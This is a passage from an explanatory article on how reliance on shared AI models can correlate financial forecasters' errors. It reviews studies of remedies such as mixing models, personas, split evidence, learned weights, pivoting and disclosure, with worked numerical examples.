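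Shared forecasts also move prices only if they change how people trade, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Xue and colleagues found that reports citing FactSet prompted 21% less abnormal trading after Mercury's launch, which suggests that investors gave them less weight. Kimbrough and colleagues found that revised forecasts gave investors more information when the analysts worked at brokers with more AI.

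In April 2026, the Bank of England's committee judged that the financial system had not yet adopted generative AI, or AI that acts on its own, in a way that posed a systemic risk. It added that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly". This fits the surveys of analysts, in which many used AI to read and few used it to forecast. But the judgement concerns regulated firms. In the opinion article, a hydrologist who had never traded describes building an automated trading system with Claude in six days and now running it on prediction markets. According to the article, bots reportedly hold 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket. Forecasters treat prices there as the opinion of a crowd, and language models receive such prices in their prompts, so bots that run on similar models could pass a shared error on to both the forecasters and the language models.

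Some forecasts of instability rest on simulations. At the Atlanta Fed panel, the investor Paul Kedrosky described one in which AI traders watched the whole market. Once they accounted for about 6% of it, they made it converge, with repeated crises. Kedrosky called the work purely experimental. The simulated traders adapt to one another's moves, so it is closer to herding than to monoculture, and the threshold depends on how strongly the designers made them react. In another simulation, based on disguised versions of seven past financial upheavals, Kedrosky's group found that language models underreacted to serious crises and overreacted to trivial events. That shared error would be more worrying, because analysts would have little chance to notice it in normal times.

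According to the opinion article, the Financial Stability Board recommends periodic surveys and regulatory reporting to monitor the use of AI. These would show how many firms use a given model, but to find out whether those firms' forecasts are wrong on the same occasions, supervisors would have to collect the forecasts and compare them with the outcomes.

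## Ways to keep forecasts independent or to correct for shared errors

Analysts can avoid a shared error by basing their forecasts on different models or different evidence. Whoever combines the forecasts can also try to remove the error afterwards. Researchers have tested most of these methods on language models and some on people, but almost none on analysts who use language models.

### Mixing models

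The simplest method is to ask several different models. Asking one model several times also helps, but the runs share whatever errors the model learned in training. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, found that the average of ten runs was much more accurate than a single run, with a Brier score of 0.114. Adding a program that resolved disagreements between the runs improved accuracy further.

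Aitchison and colleagues tested how best to divide five answers per question among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. They collected three answers from each model to 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. They then scored all 101 ways of dividing five answers among the models, with at most three from each. The best mix had two answers from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

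One test measured how much each model mattered by removing it and finding the best mix of the others. It used a Metaculus score that gives 0 to a 50% forecast and 100 to perfect foresight. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, the most of any model, although Grok ranked only third on its own. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6 points. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

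Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and 1.7 points is a small difference over 113 questions. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores 100 points more than one who gave it 5%, so two such questions would move the average by 1.8 points. The researchers also chose the best mix on the same questions they used to score it, which probably inflates its score. They consider the ranking of the models' contributions more reliable than the size of each contribution.

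An analyst could follow the same steps with current models, but should test the winning mix on new questions and would need to repeat the search whenever a developer releases a new model. However, in the ten-analyst example, giving each analyst a different model helped the consensus only if the models' errors correlated at less than one third.

### Giving one model many personas

Asking one model to play many people is cheaper than using many models. Each prompt describes a person, called a persona, and tells the model to answer as that person would.

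In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey as 2,368 different economists, for 50 rounds between 2013 and 2025. Every persona received the same press release and economic data. The researchers also ran the survey 100 times per round without a persona, and found that the personas made no significant difference to accuracy.

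The personas also disagreed very little. In a typical round, their forecasts of the next year's inflation had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human economists, and the middle half of the personas all gave the same figure. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, averaging the 2,368 personas' forecasts removed only about 0.2% of a typical persona's squared error, compared with about 6% for the human panel.

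The choice of personas may have contributed to this. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only descriptions that were about the euro area, showed knowledge of monetary policy and expressed no opinion. They rejected, for example, a description of an economist who was optimistic about American growth. More opinionated personas might disagree more, but their average would not be more accurate unless the opinions contained information.

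Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found a small benefit from personas. They used GPT-4o mini to imitate the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey, with personas based on the jobs, degrees and employers of real participants. Removing the personas raised errors in forecasting real GDP by 4% to 15%, but for most of the survey's variables the change was not statistically significant. Also removing the economic data and the median forecasts from past surveys raised the GDP errors by 53% to 757%. The simulated panel therefore owed much of its accuracy to the human consensus, so adding it to the human survey would partly count the same forecasts twice.

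Hansen and colleagues also report that their panel reproduces the dispersion of the human survey, which conflicts with Iadisernia and Camassa's result. But the standard deviations they compare appear to pool forecasts from many quarters, which would mix disagreement between forecasters with changes in the economy over time.

A persona gives the model no new information, and models find it hard to produce different answers even when the prompt asks for them.

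### Giving each forecaster different evidence

A more promising way to make copies of one model differ is to give them different documents to read. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* on 250 resolved Polymarket questions, with up to 20 articles for each. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini all read the half of the articles that best matched the question. The researchers divided the other half among the copies so that each had some articles the others had not seen. Each copy made a forecast, then revised it after reading the other copies' arguments and the articles they cited, but not their probabilities. The final forecast was the average of the three revised forecasts.

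The table shows what happened when the researchers changed parts of this procedure.

| Articles each copy read | What the copies exchanged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Partly different | Arguments and cited articles | 0.1647 |
| Partly different | Probabilities only | 0.1687 |
| Partly different | Nothing | 0.1698 |
| All the same | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 |
| All the same | Arguments only | 0.1649 |

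Only 23.2% of the events happened, so someone who knew that rate and always forecast it would have scored 0.1782. Copies that read the same articles and saw one another's probabilities did worse. Their disagreement fell by about three quarters after one round of discussion, which Li and colleagues describe as herding.

On these questions, withholding the probabilities helped about as much as splitting the articles, since the last row is almost identical to the first. On a second set of 231 questions, splitting the articles gave an additional benefit. Copies that exchanged only arguments scored 0.2212 with different articles and 0.2426 with the same ones, a significant difference. Always forecasting that set's base rate would have scored 0.2290.

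Splitting the evidence takes little compute because each copy reads less. But each forecaster may be less well informed, as Krogh and Vedelsby's networks were when trained without some of the examples. Having the forecasters exchange the articles they cite reduces that risk.

The method also depends on the articles being useful. Schneider and Schramm tried something similar with summaries of Metaculus users' comments. They divided the information on each question into three parts that did not overlap and, in some groups, gave each model one part. But a model working alone did not forecast significantly better when given more of this information, so the models had little to gain from sharing their parts.

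A team of analysts could have one member listen to the earnings call, another visit the shops and a third read the model's summary, and have all three write their forecasts before they talk. No one appears to have tried this with teams of analysts.

### Learning weights from past errors

Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody knows how the forecasters' errors are related. With a record of past forecasts and outcomes, a program can estimate better weights, some of which may be negative. Suppose model A typically misses by 8 cents and model B by 12, and their errors correlate at 0.9. The best combination gives A a weight of 164% and B a weight of −64%. B usually makes a larger version of A's error, so when B's forecast is above A's, the true figure is probably below both. This combination typically misses by 7.1 cents, versus 8 for A alone.

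Such weights can become inaccurate when a model changes. If an update to one of the models lowers the correlation to 0.6, forecasts made with the same weights miss by 10.5 cents, which is worse than ignoring B.

Douven tested learned weights on 15 models that answered questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without searching the web. Douven estimated the weights from 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that had resolved after every model's training data ended. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the models' forecasts into a probability, had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average.

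Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than the plain average and achieves almost nine tenths of the regression's improvement over it. The regression beat the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so it gained mostly on a few where the average was confidently wrong. Douven also found a formula using only two models that scored 0.243, but it can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%.

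But caution does not explain everything. In pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, the regression gave the first a higher probability 63% of the time. The plain average did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Douven found that the size of a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) and hardly at all to its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative. We would expect this from the two-model example, but with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual standard for significance. Some models had probably seen the outcomes of the older questions, so the weights may reflect errors that do not occur on new questions.

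Peng and colleagues tested learned weights on a larger scale, using ForecastBench. They formed 1,121 pairs of models and measured how often a pair matched or beat a third model that was more accurate than either member of the pair. This happened for 28.1% of pairs with learned weights, compared with 6.2% with equal weights. Using three to five models instead of two added little.

The study randomly split the questions into training and test halves, so related questions could fall into both. A real forecaster can learn only from past questions. The study also used the test questions to pick the strongest model and the best pairs, so someone choosing a pair in advance should expect worse results.

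A model's forecast can also improve a better forecast when the two are combined. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) studied 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of four language models had a Brier score about 25% worse than these existing forecasts. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved the score by 3.35%, with an uncertainty range of 1.8% to 4.9%.

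What matters is whether the outcome tends to fall on the model's side of the existing forecast. Write d for the model's forecast minus the existing one, and e for the existing forecast minus the outcome. Then:

best weight on the model = −(average of d × e) / (average of d²)

improvement in the Brier score = (best weight)² × (average of d²)

If the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points and the best weight is 20%, the improvement is 0.2² × 0.2², or 0.0016. The best weight on the models' forecasts was higher in thinly traded markets and small crowds, perhaps because market prices and crowd forecasts there left out more of the information the models had.

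The main drawback of learned weights is that estimating them requires many resolved questions. Tiwari and colleagues kept the existing forecast unchanged until 150 earlier questions had resolved. An analyst who forecasts quarterly earnings for ten companies would need almost four years to collect that many, and would probably have changed models several times by then.

### Writing down a forecast first

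An analyst can preserve her own information by recording a forecast before she consults a model. She then asks the model, combines the two forecasts as she thinks best and publishes the result. Whoever compiles the consensus averages the analysts' first forecasts and adds the model's forecast once, appropriately weighted. In the ten-analyst example, this lowers the typical miss of the consensus from 4.8 cents to 2.9. The analysts' published forecasts don't change, so none of them becomes less accurate.

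The best evidence that people should forecast before seeing others' forecasts is the Estimize experiment, where blind forecasts produced a better consensus. Tiwari and colleagues found something similar with language models. When they showed a model the existing forecast before asking for its own, the improvement available from combining the two fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A model's forecast is less useful to someone who knows the market price if the model has seen that price too.

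No published study appears to have tested the procedure with analysts who use chatbots, and it could fail in practice. An analyst who has already read a model's summary of the earnings report may include the warehouse sale in her first forecast, so she would have to write that forecast before seeing either the summary or the model's forecast. She also has little reason to work hard on a figure nobody checks. Her employer could score both figures, which would also show how much the model was helping her.

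### Removing the shared part afterwards

Sometimes the analysts have already consulted the model and nobody recorded their earlier views. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes a method called pivoting to recover some of the lost information. Each forecaster gives her own estimate and guesses the average of the others' estimates. Comparing the two answers helps separate what everyone knows from what each person knows privately.

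Suppose ten analysts each give two thirds of the weight to the same model's forecast and one third to an estimate from their own research. The model forecasts $2.00 for the retailer and the analysts' own estimates average $1.82, so the consensus is $1.94. When an analyst guesses what the others will forecast, she knows that they also give the model two thirds of the weight. She cannot see their own estimates, but expects them to average the same as her published forecast. Her guess is therefore two thirds of $2.00 plus one third of her published forecast. The ten guesses average $1.98.

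The guesses are closer to the model than the forecasts are, because each analyst counts the model twice when she guesses. The 4-cent gap shows the direction in which the shared information is pulling the consensus. The simplest version, minimal pivoting, moves the consensus by the size of the gap in the opposite direction:

pivoted forecast = consensus + (consensus − average guess) = $1.94 − $0.04 = $1.90

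This doesn't require knowing the weights. Someone who knew how much weight the analysts gave the model, and how accurate the model and the analysts were, could work out the best adjustment, which here is 2.25 times the gap and gives $1.85. The table shows how each version would perform over many forecasts, using the accuracies from the ten-analyst example.

| Consensus | Effective weight on the model | Typical miss |
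|---|---|---|
| Average of published forecasts | 2/3 | 4.8 cents |
| Minimal pivoting | 4/9 | 3.6 cents |
| Best adjustment | 1/6 | 2.9 cents |
| Average of the analysts' own estimates | 0 | 3.2 cents |

Minimal pivoting recovers most of the loss but leaves the group's forecast slightly less accurate than it would have been without the model. With only three analysts, minimal pivoting would be almost exactly right, because a small group should give the model more weight.

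The method fails if the analysts do not realise that their colleagues use the same model. An analyst who thinks the others work independently will guess that their average is close to her own forecast. The gap between the two then disappears, and the method corrects nothing. It also fails if every analyst can see a published consensus and repeats it as her guess.

Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* describes three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two with real-world forecasts. Overall, minimal pivoting could be significantly more accurate than the average. In an experiment where people estimated the bias of a coin, it helped most when the coin was close to fair and less when the coin almost always landed the same way, so it may also help less with probabilities near 0% or 100%.

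*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) develops pivoting for crowds in which some people have only the shared information, others also have private information, and the person combining the forecasts does not know how many there are of each. Analysts who use AI may well be such a crowd, if some repeat the model's figure and others still do their own research. But the main experiments on pivoting predate widespread use of chatbots, and nobody appears to have tried it on forecasters who share one.

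### Disclosure and pay

Analysts could also report which model they used, what it forecast and how much weight they gave it. In the example, a compiler who knew that the model forecast $2.00 and had two thirds of the weight could subtract its share from the $1.94 consensus and recover the $1.82. The result is sensitive to errors in the reported weight. If the analysts had given the model 60% of the weight but reported two thirds, the compiler would arrive at $1.78. Many analysts could not state a weight, because they use a model to read documents and never ask it for a forecast. A list of their models and data providers would still help a compiler find forecasts that are likely to share errors. No one seems to have tested whether disclosure makes a consensus more accurate.

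Employers or survey organisers could instead pay each analyst according to how much their forecast reduces the error of the consensus, found by calculating that error with and without the forecast. Aitchison and colleagues' removal test makes much the same comparison for models.

If all ten analysts in the example were paid this way, each would do best to give the model a weight of one sixth, which is the best weight for the consensus. The payment would also reward private research, since a forecast that repeats the model adds almost nothing to the consensus. But each analyst's own forecast would be less accurate, so clients who follow a single analyst would be worse off.

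Paying only one analyst this way would work badly. Her best strategy would be to give the model a weight of −133%, to cancel out her colleagues' reliance on it. The consensus's typical miss would fall from 4.8 cents to 4.2, but her own would rise to 25 cents, which would badly mislead anyone who read her forecast alone. Organisers could avoid this by asking for two figures, one for clients and one for the consensus, and paying for each separately.

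Each analyst in a group of ten has only a small effect on the consensus, so it would take many forecasts to tell a useful contributor from a lucky one. This kind of pay, like disclosure, has largely not been tested on analysts who use AI.
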